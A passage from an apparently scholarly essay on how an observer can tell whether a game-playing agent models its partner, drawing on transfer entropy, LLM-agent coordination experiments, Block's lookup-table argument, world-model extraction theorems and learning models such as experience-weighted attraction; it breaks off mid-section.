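Suppose a tit-for-tat player faces a partner who chooses each move by flipping a coin. The player's next move has a probability of 1/2 given only its own past moves, and a probability of 1 once the partner's last move is also known. The transfer entropy from the partner to the player is therefore log₂ 2, or one bit per round. It is zero from the player to the partner, because nothing predicts the coin flips. This asymmetry is the advantage of transfer entropy over an ordinary correlation, which is the same in both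 directions.

The delayed signal also gives one bit of transfer entropy, although the players in that example have no contact. If an observer who knows the signal conditions both probabilities on it, the transfer entropy falls to zero. Schreiber suggests this remedy for a known common cause, but it doesn't help with an unknown one. When he analysed the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient, he found more transfer from heart to breath than from breath to heart, but added that both could be responding to an outside trigger.

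Cycles cause a different problem. In the three-round cycle, the first player follows D sometimes with D and sometimes with C. If the observer sets *k* = 1, the partner's last move resolves this uncertainty and the transfer entropy is 2/3 of a bit, even if both players are clocks. With *k* = 2, the player's own past predicts every move and the transfer entropy is zero, even if both players react in every round. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, recommend using as much of the player's own past as possible. This avoids finding influence between clocks, but in a cycle it always misses the influence between players who react.

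Lizier and Prokopenko show the second error in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule based on their own value and their two neighbours' values. Under the rule they studied, much of the row settles into a background where each cell repeats a four-step sequence. A cell with only two states couldn't produce a sequence that long by itself, so it must rely on its neighbours. Yet transfer entropy with *k* = 16 is close to zero there. A second measure, of how much a cell would change if somebody imposed a different value on its neighbour, is as strong there as in the rest of the row. They consider both results correct, because the neighbour adds nothing to the prediction but still causes the cell's next value. The observer in a repeated game wants to know about the cause, and Lizier and Prokopenko argue that measuring it generally requires an intervention.

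James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, object to the idea that transfer entropy measures something that passes from one process to another. Their first example is, in effect, win-stay-lose-shift. If cooperation is 0 and defection is 1, the player's next move is *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *x*<sub>*t*</sub> ⊕ *y*<sub>*t*</sub>, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two moves is a defection. If the partner chooses every move by a coin flip, and the player chose its opening move the same way, the transfer entropy from the partner to the player is one bit, the largest value possible with two moves. But neither the partner's past nor the player's own past helps to predict the player's next move unless the two are combined, so there is no more reason to credit the bit to the partner than to the player.

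This matters to someone measuring how much information moves between two agents, but less to an observer who only wants to know whether the player reacts, because this player does. James and colleagues accept that a positive value implies some influence, though perhaps an indirect one. The delayed coin flip is an exception, because the hidden signal produces a positive value without either player influencing the other.

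Their second example is more serious for an observer of groups. Two players choose their moves by coin flip, and a third defects exactly when one of them, but not both, defected in the previous round. The transfer entropy from either of them to the third player is zero, although together they determine everything it does. An observer who tested the players two at a time would conclude that none of them reacted to any other. If the observer conditions on one coin-flipper's past, the transfer entropy from the other to the third player is one bit.

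To describe such cases, James and colleagues use partial information decomposition. It divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂ ; *Y*) = *R* + *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *S*

*R* is redundant information, which either source provides. *U*₁ and *U*₂ are unique to one source, and *S* is synergy, which only the two together provide. Transfer entropy is the partner's unique information plus the synergy between the two pasts, and in the win-stay-lose-shift example all of it is synergy. Some researchers would count only the unique information as information flow, but James and colleagues note that there is no broadly accepted way to measure it. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) uses one proposal, intrinsic transfer entropy, which leaves out the synergy. If the intrinsic and ordinary transfer entropies are equal, there was no synergy.

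### Language-model agents that hear only about the group

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this decomposition to groups of language-model agents playing a number-guessing game. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. If the target is 55, the total is too low when all ten guess 5 and too high when all ten guess 6, so identical agents swing between the two. The group can reach 55 only if some agents guess higher than others.

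The agents all receive the same feedback, which is whether the total of their guesses is too high or too low. One agent's guess can affect another's only by changing that feedback, so each agent can react to the others only as a group.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to search by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
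- The persona prompt added a short character description, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the persona and the midpoint search, but also asked agents to think through what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adapt "to complement the group".

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into high and low. One test measured the synergy in how two agents' current guesses predict their next pair of guesses. A second checked whether the group's total error gave more information about its next error than the sum of what the individual guesses gave separately. A third measured how much information three agents' guesses gave about the group's next error. A separate statistical model tested whether agents differed consistently in how high they guessed or how they adjusted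 over time.

Estimates of information from short records tend to be too high, so Riedl compared them with shuffled versions of the same data. The row shuffle exchanges guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the total but removes any lasting roles. The column shuffle, as the appendix describes it, rearranges short blocks of rounds in the same way for all agents, which breaks up longer sequences but keeps each round's guesses together. A result that survives only the column shuffle shows that the order of the rounds matters, but the order could also matter for agents that follow a shared signal. Riedl therefore also removed time trends and, in some tests, compared the groups with simulated agents that all search in the same way.

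With GPT-4.1, success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. The prompts differed most clearly in the test with three agents. After correction for bias, the agents' guesses carried essentially no information about the group's next error under the plain and persona prompts, but were clearly informative under the third prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). The agents also differed from each other most consistently under that prompt.

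The results for synergy are less consistent. The share of groups with significant pairwise synergy was 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and only 18% with the third prompt. When Riedl sorted guesses into three bins instead of two and removed time trends, the third prompt showed no sign of synergy (p = 0.99). When he compared the groups with the simulated searchers instead, only the third prompt showed signs of it (p = 0.025). The test using the group's total error was significant in only about 3.5% of individual groups, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the pooled results were highly significant. On his web page for the project, Riedl describes the third prompt as producing "strong, sustained emergence capacity", which is more than these figures support.

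He repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups for each combination of model and prompt. Each table entry gives the results for the plain, persona and third prompts, in that order.

| Model | Groups that succeeded | Groups with consistent differences between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% |
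| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% |
| Qwen3 | 51%, 71%, 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% |

Compared with personas alone, the instruction to think about others made consistent differences more common in the three more capable models, but success fell in three of the four models and rose by only two points in the other. The smallest model mostly swung between too high and too low. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles about whether the others had changed their guesses, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered more than once.

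The experiment ran many groups in each condition and varied only the prompt, so it is good evidence that the third prompt changed how the groups behaved. It doesn't show that the agents predicted each other, because that prompt told agents both to think about others and to complement the group, and the second instruction alone could have produced the effect. Riedl found that adding a third agent's guess to the most informative pair added almost no information, and suggests that agents were adjusting to the group signal instead of forming links with particular partners. He also warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, since much simpler systems can produce it.

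The agents' written reasoning mentions other agents, but it isn't part of the joint record, and a prediction in the text may not have affected the agent's guess. One agent wrote that others might choose 4 or 5, or perhaps 7 or 8, and then kept to 6 as "the most efficient" choice.

Agents can also complement each other by following fixed rules. Suppose the target is 55 and ten agents search by midpoints, rounding down, until each has learned that 5 was too low and 6 too high. If five have a rule to then take the lower number and five have a rule to take the higher, their next guesses add up to 55. The agents have reacted to the group's feedback and filled different roles without predicting what any other agent would do. A fourth prompt that gave agents different rules of this kind, without mentioning other agents, would test whether thinking about others added anything.

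## What a recovered machine says about representation

Suppose an observer has completely recovered a player's minimal machine and knows how the player would respond to every possible partner. The observer still cannot conclude that a player with only two states has no room for a model of its partner, or that a player who does well against everyone must have one.

### A planner with the machine of grim trigger

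For example, a player might be certain that its partner plays either grim trigger or always defect, with equal odds. It maximises its expected points with a discount factor of 0.9, so a point in the next round counts for 0.9 of a point now. Getting 3 points in every round is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and getting 1 point in every round after the first is worth 9. The table shows the value of each opening move if the player plays optimally afterwards.

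| Opening move | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner plays always defect | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 in every round: 30 | 0 now, then 1 a round: 9 | 19.5 |
| D | 5 now, then 1 a round: 14 | 1 in every round: 10 | 12 |

The player therefore opens with C, and the partner's opening move reveals its strategy. If the partner cooperated, it must be playing grim trigger, and the player keeps cooperating because cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. If the partner defected, it must be playing always defect, and the player defects for the rest of the game.

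A real partner could also do things that the player considers impossible, such as defecting in round 8 after seven rounds of mutual cooperation, or cooperating after a defection. Bayes' rule gives no new belief in these cases, because it would require dividing by zero, so we have to add an assumption. Suppose that after any defection the player permanently believes its partner will defect in every later round. It then makes the same moves as grim trigger against every partner.

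The player can hold three beliefs: equal odds, certainty that the partner plays grim trigger, and certainty that the partner will always defect from now on. The minimal machine has only two states because the player cooperates under the first two beliefs and responds the same way to whatever happens next. So the observer can't tell from the machine that the player learned its partner's strategy in the first round.

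We can't infer the player's initial odds from the machine either. If the player gives grim trigger a probability of *p*, cooperating is worth 9 + 21*p* and defecting 10 + 4*p*, so it cooperates whenever *p* is above 1/17. A player that gives grim trigger a 6% chance has the same machine as one that is sure of it.

More generally, if a planner reaches only finitely many beliefs and its belief determines its move, it has an equivalent state machine. Each belief becomes a state, and the planner's move under that belief becomes the state's action. For each move the partner could make next, an arrow leads to the belief the planner would then hold. Merging equivalent states gives the minimal machine, which can't have more states than the planner has beliefs. So if a recovered machine has four states, any such planner behind it must distinguish at least four beliefs, though the behavior may not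 have come from a planner.

If the planner considers a fixed list of deterministic machines, the number of beliefs is finite, because each of the partner's moves either eliminates a candidate or takes it to its next state. With candidates of *n*₁, *n*₂, … states, there are at most (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)… combinations, which is six for grim trigger and always defect. If the planner allows for slips, each move only shifts the odds, and the planner can reach infinitely many beliefs. Even then, its minimal machine may be tiny. A fictitious player that cares only about the current round of the prisoner's dilemma keeps updating its estimate of its partner and works out the best reply every round, but its minimal machine has one state because the best reply is always to defect.

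### Clever behaviour from a table

The opposite inference is from clever play to a model inside the agent. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument against inferences of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), although his subject was intelligence in general. He defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He argues against a refined version of the Turing test, which counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone types.

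Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on. In another version, the programmers choose a single reply to each remark and arrange the conversations as a tree. Block judges that either machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any hour-long test.

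A programmer could run a sophisticated predictor through every possible ten-round game, write down its moves, and give the list to a program that only looks them up. The program would play exactly as the predictor does without predicting anything. The list forms a tree of possible histories with the predictor's move at each one, and an observer who merges histories into states starts from the same kind of tree.

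One objection is that this argument would rule out intelligence in every machine, because programmers are behind all of them. Block replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whereas his machine's programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares his machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The brilliant play is no evidence of the relayer's ability. He also denies that psychologism favours human ways of thinking. Martians could process information very differently from people and still be intelligent, as long as they didn't process it the way his machine does.

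The relayer's moves came from grandmasters, and the table's moves came from whoever filled it in. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, allows for such outside sources when he asks whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He roughly means an architecture with a model of the world, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will reach the goal. He conjectures that this architecture must exist somewhere, in the program, in its causal history or in the process that drew attention to it. A lookup table is therefore not a counterexample if the only way to produce it was to run such an architecture. He considers the question poorly specified because neither "agent-like behaviour" nor "agent-like architecture" has a settled definition.

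The conjecture is more plausible for large tables than for small machines. Grim trigger is one of only 64 two-state machines, so a person could draw it at random without planning anything, but nobody would get a good hundred-round table that way.

### How large the table would have to be

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, shows how an observer can exclude a table if the program's length is known. A table needs an entry for every input that it answers, while a program that computes the answers stays the same length however many inputs it receives. Suppose that a table has *m* entries, counting both inputs and outputs, and that the *i*-th distinct entry occurs *n*<sub>*i*</sub> times. Even with the best possible code for compressing the entries, its length in bits is at least

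*L*<sub>min</sub> = ∑<sub>*i*</sub> *n*<sub>*i*</sub> log₂(*m*/*n*<sub>*i*</sub>)

In Harwood's example, a million-bit program adds a thousand zeros to any string it receives. Once it has given about 31,500 correct answers, it can't be a lookup table, because a table holding that many answers would need more than a million bits.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the inputs are the partner's possible histories, and a complete table for *T* rounds needs an entry for each of 2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1 histories. If half the entries are C, Harwood's formula gives about 2<sup>*T*</sup>(*T* + 3) bits. The number of histories grows even faster in rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent has three moves.

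| Rounds | Histories, prisoner's dilemma | Smallest complete table | Histories, rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 1.7 kilobytes | 29,524 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3 megabytes | 1.7 billion |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 4.4 gigabytes | 103 trillion |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10³¹ bytes | 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ |

No computer could store the table for a hundred rounds, whereas a program for the planner described above doesn't get longer when the number of rounds goes from ten to a hundred. But this argument is of little use to an observer who has only a joint record. Such a record contains one history per round, so a table that reproduces a thousand rounds needs a thousand entries, or about 1.6 kilobytes by the same formula. The table becomes too large to store only if the observer knows how the player would respond to a large share of all possible histories, which requires active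 observation and many restarts. The observer also needs to know the program's length, which is not in the record.

Ruling out a lookup table also leaves every other kind of program, including those that predict nothing. When commenters on Harwood's post ask about a program that simplifies its input and then looks up the result, Harwood replies that it may not count as a lookup table, because the simplifying step can capture something about the function. Tit-for-tat works this way. It discards everything except its partner's last move and looks that up in a two-row table. By Harwood's criterion it is not a lookup table, but it has no model of its partner either. An observer who preferred short programs would even mistake the planner above for grim trigger, which is shorter to write down than a planner with odds, payoffs and a discount factor.

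Harwood and Block disagree about complete tables. Harwood accepts that a table covering every possible input differs little from a program that computes the answers. The distinction matters to him because in most interesting cases a table would eventually receive an input it doesn't cover. Block's machine covers everything a judge could type in an hour, and he still denies that it is intelligent. The disagreement can arise in practice for a ten-round game, since a table of every history fits in 1.7 kilobytes. Someone who only wants to predict the player's moves can accept Harwood's answer, but it doesn't settle whether the player predicts its partner.

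### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

A more recent argument starts from how many different goals an agent can achieve. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
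- Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions.
- The agent accepts goals. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is a failure rate, not the chance of another round.

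The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose the environment is a partner that plays tit-for-tat but forgives 30% of defections, and its state is the outcome of the previous round. To recover the 30%, an experimenter asks about the next ten occasions on which the agent has just defected against a cooperating partner and now cooperates. If the agent opens with C, its goal is for the partner to forgive it on at most *r* of these occasions, and if it opens with D, on more than *r*.

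When *r* is 2, the agent should open with D, because the chance of being forgiven more than twice is 62%. When *r* is 3, it should open with C, because the chance of being forgiven at most three times is 65%. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability of forgiveness is roughly 3 in 10, and can repeat the process for every state, action and result to recover the whole environment.

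A less capable agent may switch at the wrong value of *r*, which makes the estimate less exact. If the true probability is *P* and the estimate is *P̂*, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *P* = 0.3 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and at most about 0.02 for goals of up to 1,001 steps. Even an agent with a high failure rate reveals an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

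Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents broke the last assumption, because they failed completely at some goals of every length. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that is good only at immediate goals, even if it is optimal. To bring about a result in the next step, an agent only needs to know which action makes that result most likely, not how likely it is.

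The theorem concerns the information in an agent's policy, which is its choice of action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show whether the agent uses a model to plan. A vast table of histories, goals and actions would also meet the theorem's conditions if its entries were good enough, and an experimenter could extract a model of the environment from it with the same questions. The theorem therefore doesn't answer Block, who would say that the table's author had the model.

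It improves on the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem only shows that, under strong assumptions, the controller must follow a deterministic policy, which could mean taking the same action in every state. By that standard, a strategy of always defecting would count as a model of its partner, even though it ignores what the partner does.

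Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent no longer has to see the environment's state, and it may choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that picked between the two goals by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

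Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. In the example, the experimenter could ask whether the agent would rather bet on the partner forgiving it *r* times in a row or refusing *s* times in a row. Each answer shows which of *P*<sup>*r*</sup> and (1 − *P*)<sup>*s*</sup> is larger, and with enough comparisons the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

### The partner as the environment

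The forgiving partner and ordinary tit-for-tat both satisfy the assumptions of Richens and colleagues. If the partner is deterministic, every transition probability is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero, so the agent's choices would reveal exactly how the partner responds.

Other partners don't satisfy the assumptions. After one defection, grim trigger never returns to cooperation, so the agent can't defect against it ten times while it is cooperating. A partner that uses fictitious play may need infinitely many states.

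Rubinstein's three-round punisher has only four states, but the agent can't tell from the latest move which of the three punishing states the punisher is in. Cifuentes's extension allows hidden states, but its goals refer to them directly. For example, a goal might be to get the partner into its second punishing state, which an agent can achieve without knowing it. In the proof, the best policy chooses between the two goals with its first move and then acts at random until it has reached the named state often enough. The agent only has to work out which of the two results is more likely.

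In a repeated game, goals are more naturally set in terms of moves the agent can see. Cifuentes concedes that an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. His extreme example is an environment in which every state looks the same. A partner that has many states but cooperates in all of them would be such an environment. The agent could safely ignore the partner's states because they all merge in the minimal machine. Cifuentes leaves open how much an experimenter could recover in less extreme cases.

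Even with a suitable partner, a joint record lacks the evidence the method needs. The method compares an agent's opening moves under many goals, but in an ordinary game the agent has the same goal throughout, usually to earn points. An active observer who plays as the partner can choose the situations the agent faces but can't change its goal. The comparison would be possible only with an agent that follows instructions or one whose payoffs the experimenter can change.

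When the planner from the beginning of this section opens with C, an observer who knows that it is this kind of planner can infer that *p*, its probability for grim trigger, is at least 1/17. Further rounds of mutual cooperation reveal nothing more about *p* if the goal stays fixed. An experimenter can learn more by changing the goal, raising the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to *x* and starting a new game for each value. As long as *x* is below 21, the planner cooperates when *p* is above 1/(22 − *x*). If *p* is 1/2, the planner will switch to defection when *x* passes 20, and the experimenter can infer *p* from that switch.

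### When a state represents the partner

This leaves open when something inside a player counts as representing its partner. Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals if doing so predicts its behaviour well. Tit-for-tat qualifies, because we can predict everything it does by describing it as expecting its partner to repeat their last move and wanting to match that move. But we can predict the same behaviour with the shorter description that it copies its partner's last move, which mentions no beliefs.

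In rock-paper-scissors we don't need to invent an unusual goal, because each throw is the best reply to exactly one other throw. Any rule for responding to an opponent is therefore also the best reply to some prediction. A player that copies its opponent's last throw acts exactly like one that expects the opponent to throw next whatever its last throw beats. After the opponent throws rock, for example, the predicting player expects scissors and so throws rock. If successful prediction by the observer were enough, every deterministic player of this game would count as predicting its opponent.

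For Block, the answer depends on what happens between seeing a move and making one. If his argument extends from intelligence to models of a partner, two tit-for-tat players with identical minimal machines can differ in whether they have a model. A player that works out what its partner will do and then matches it has one, while a player that just copies does not. Block says that his machine lacks a certain "richness", perhaps something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he can't be more specific about the processing required. An observer who accepts his view would therefore need to examine the player's internal processing without knowing what to look for.

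A formal account comes from Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. Like Dennett, they treat beliefs as a matter of interpretation, but an interpretation has to pass a mathematical test. It consists of two parts. A map *ψ* assigns to each state *y* of the machine a belief, which is a probability distribution over hidden states *h* of the outside world. A model *κ* gives the probability that the world moves from *h* to *h*′ and produces an observation *s*. The interpretation is consistent if the machine's changes of state match Bayes' rule. For a deterministic machine with finitely many states, this means that

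*ψ*(*y*′)(*h*′) = ∑<sub>*h*</sub> *ψ*(*y*)(*h*) *κ*(*h*′, *s* | *h*) / *P*<sub>*y*</sub>(*s*)

where *y*′ is the state that the machine enters from *y* after observing *s*, and *P*<sub>*y*</sub>(*s*) is the probability that its belief in state *y* gave to *s*. The condition doesn't apply to observations that the machine considered impossible.

Tit-for-tat passes this test if we take the hidden state to be the partner's last move and read each of the machine's two states as certainty about that move. After the partner plays D, for example, the machine enters its D state, and Bayes' rule also gives certainty that the last move was D. In this sense, the state represents something about the partner.

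Tit-for-tat's state can be read as a belief about the partner's last move, but we can't recover from the machine any prediction of the partner's next move that the player uses to choose its own. A forecast that the partner repeats its last move 90% of the time is consistent with this reading, but so is a forecast of 50% or 10%, because tit-for-tat makes the same moves under all of them.

A stranger reading is also consistent, in which the C state is certainty that the partner always cooperates and the D state is certainty that it always defects. In this reading, whenever the partner changes its move, the machine observes something it considered impossible and switches to the opposite certainty. Virgo and colleagues accept such cases to allow for beliefs that are consistent but wrong. They also acknowledge that a machine may have several interpretations and that its dynamics can't show which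 is correct. Wider context, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for, might show this. Garrabrant's conjecture likewise involves the program's history, not just the program itself.

Go-By-Majority, which cooperates if its partner has cooperated at least half the time, shows how sophisticated these readings can be. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine that stores only the difference between its counts of two kinds of observation, and they interpret it as inferring which of two biased coins produces them. Suppose that one coin lands on "cooperate" 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the odds favour the first coin by 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. So even if its program only counts moves, Go-By-Majority cooperates exactly when the more cooperative coin is at least as likely as the other.

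Some machines have only trivial interpretations. If an observation could take a finite machine from its current state to any other, all its states would have to carry the same belief, so the state could not represent anything learned from the partner. So an observer who estimates a machine from a record and gives every possible transition some small probability rules out all nontrivial interpretations, whatever the player is really like.

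Virgo and colleagues consider only how a machine responds to its inputs, and leave actions and goals for later work. Merging states because they lead to the same actions can therefore remove an interpretation. The planner's three beliefs pass the consistency test when each has its own state. In the two-state minimal machine, the cooperating state would have to mean both equal odds and certainty that the partner plays grim trigger. The observer can still find other consistent interpretations of that machine, but not the one that matches the planner's beliefs.

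## Behavioural tests for a model of the other agent

A planner and a lookup table can have the same minimal machine, so recovering the machine does not show whether a player predicts its partner. Economists and psychologists usually ask the narrower question of whether a learning rule that includes a model of the partner fits a player's moves better than one that doesn't. The result can favour one rule over the other, but it can't exclude every possible player that lacks a model.

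The usual rule for a player without a model is reinforcement learning, in which moves that have earned high payoffs become more likely. Unlike a reinforcement learner, a player that predicts its partner should respond to payoffs it missed as well as those it received, adjust quickly when the partner's incentives change, and exploit patterns in the partner's moves, although some players without a model do these things too.

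### Payoffs the player did not receive

A reinforcement learner keeps a number for each of its moves, called the move's attraction or value. After each round, a simple version changes only the attraction of the move *j* that it just made, from *A*<sub>*j*</sub> to

*A*<sub>*j*</sub> + α(*r* − *A*<sub>*j*</sub>)

where *r* is the payoff it received and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. It then chooses at random but favours moves with high attractions. Under the common logit rule, the probability of move *j* is e<sup>λ*A*<sub>*j*</sub></sup> divided by the sum of the same expression over all moves, and a larger λ makes the choice less random. This learner doesn't have to know the rules of the game, or even that it has an opponent.

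Fictitious play, which counts the opponent's past moves, needs both. If the opponent has made move *s* in *n*(*s*) of *t* rounds, the player expects *s* next with probability *n*(*s*)/*t*. It then works out the expected payoff of each of its own moves and chooses the best:

*E*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*) = ∑<sub>*s*</sub> (*n*(*s*)/*t*) π(*j*, *s*)

Here π(*j*, *s*) is the payoff of move *j* against move *s*. When the opponent makes a new move *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, the expected payoff of every move changes:

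*E*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*) = [(*t* − 1)*E*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t* − 1) + π(*j*, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)] / *t*

In fictitious play, the expected payoff of a move is the average of what it would have earned in every round so far. Payoffs the agent would have received from moves it didn't choose therefore count as much as those it did receive, while reinforcement ignores them.

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, use this to combine the two rules. In their model, a player updates a measure of its experience, *N*, and the attraction of every move:

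*N*(*t*) = ρ*N*(*t* − 1) + 1

*A*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*) = {φ*N*(*t* − 1)*A*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t* − 1) + [δ + (1 − δ)*I*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*)] π(*j*, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)} / *N*(*t*)

*I*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*) is 1 if the player chose move *j* in round *t* and 0 otherwise. φ controls how fast old attractions fade, and ρ controls how fast old experience fades. The chosen move gets credit for its full payoff, and every other move gets credit for a share δ of what it would have earned. If δ and ρ are both 0, the model is a form of reinforcement learning. If δ is 1 and φ equals ρ, it is a form of belief learning. Fictitious play is the case of belief learning in which nothing fades and the player always takes the best move.

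Suppose that a player with no earlier experience throws rock in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and its opponent throws paper. The player loses a point, but it would have tied with paper and won with scissors. With λ at 1, its next throw has these probabilities:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against paper | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reinforcement, δ = 0 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
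| Halfway, δ = 0.5 | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| Belief learning, δ = 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |

The reinforcement learner has learned only that rock did badly, while the belief learner has also learned that scissors would have won.

Camerer and Ho generally estimated δ at about 0.5 in three sets of experimental data, so people responded to missed payoffs roughly half as strongly as to received ones. The combined model usually did better than both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning. Of those two, reinforcement often fitted the estimation data better but often predicted held-out data worse.

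A high δ is still not evidence that a player predicts its opponent's throw. A player could keep a running average of what each throw would have earned and choose the throw with the highest average. It would make the same throws as fictitious play in every round without working out what its opponent will do. The estimate of δ therefore shows which information a player uses. To know what its other throws would have earned, a player needs only the rules of the game and the opponent's last throw.

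### Changing the payoffs

A player that keeps a running average of each move's payoff and a player that predicts its opponent's moves choose differently when the payoffs change. Suppose an opponent has thrown rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times. Against it, rock would have earned an average of −0.1 points a round, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2, so both players throw paper. The experimenter then announces that a win with scissors is worth 5 points.

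A player that predicts a 30% chance of paper and a 50% chance of rock can work out that scissors now earns 5 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 1 point a round, and it switches immediately. A player that keeps a running average of each move's payoff still values scissors at −0.2. If the opponent's habits don't change, scissors takes about 72 more rounds to overtake paper in those averages. A pure reinforcement learner that sticks to paper never detects the change.

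Changing the opponent's payoffs is a harder test. Suppose the opponent, not the player, will now get 5 points for winning with scissors. A player that only counts throws has no reason to respond until the opponent's throws change. A player that models its opponent as wanting points may expect more scissors and throw rock in the next round. Neither reinforcement nor fictitious play would explain that response, so it is good evidence that the player models the opponent's goals. A player that doesn't respond may still have a simpler model of the opponent, such as a count of its throws.

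Both tests require an observer who can change the payoffs. A reflexive player could also pass them if its rules happened to cover the announcement. Announcing many different changes makes this less plausible, because the player would need a rule for each.

### Exploiting a pattern

An opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors is easy to beat, but fictitious play does worse against it than random throws would. After a rock, rock has the highest count, so the player throws paper and ties with the opponent's paper. After a rock and a paper, paper still has the highest expected payoff, so the player throws it again and loses to scissors. After all three, the counts are level and the player has to guess. Overall, it wins one round in nine and loses a third of a point per round on average. This player has a model of its opponent, but the model leaves out the order of the throws.

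A reinforcement learner can beat the same opponent if it remembers the last round. It stores three attractions for each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round, instead of three in total. Once scissors has won often enough after the opponent played rock, the learner plays scissors whenever the opponent has just played rock, although it never predicts paper. Beating a pattern therefore shows that a player keeps track of the right part of the past, but not that it uses this to predict the opponent's next move.

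Learning speed helps a little in telling whether a player models its opponent. A player that counts what follows each of the opponent's throws learns the whole cycle from three transitions. A player that tries throws at random after each of the opponent's three throws, and keeps whichever wins, needs two tries per throw on average, or six rounds. If the opponent sometimes departs from its pattern, both players need longer, and the observer has to compare average learning speeds instead of single rounds.

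### Describing a player as an agent or a device

These tests compare one learning rule with another, whereas *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two general ways of describing a system. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description specifies a goal and derives the outputs as the actions that would best achieve it in a given environment.

Their examples come from Dennett. Describing a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so a device description is better. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's move-proposing network can play Go well without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would take an enormous list of weights, but the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

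The comparison starts from equal odds and applies Bayes' rule:

*P*(agent | record) = *M*<sub>*g*</sub> / (*M*<sub>*g*</sub> + *M*<sub>*d*</sub>)

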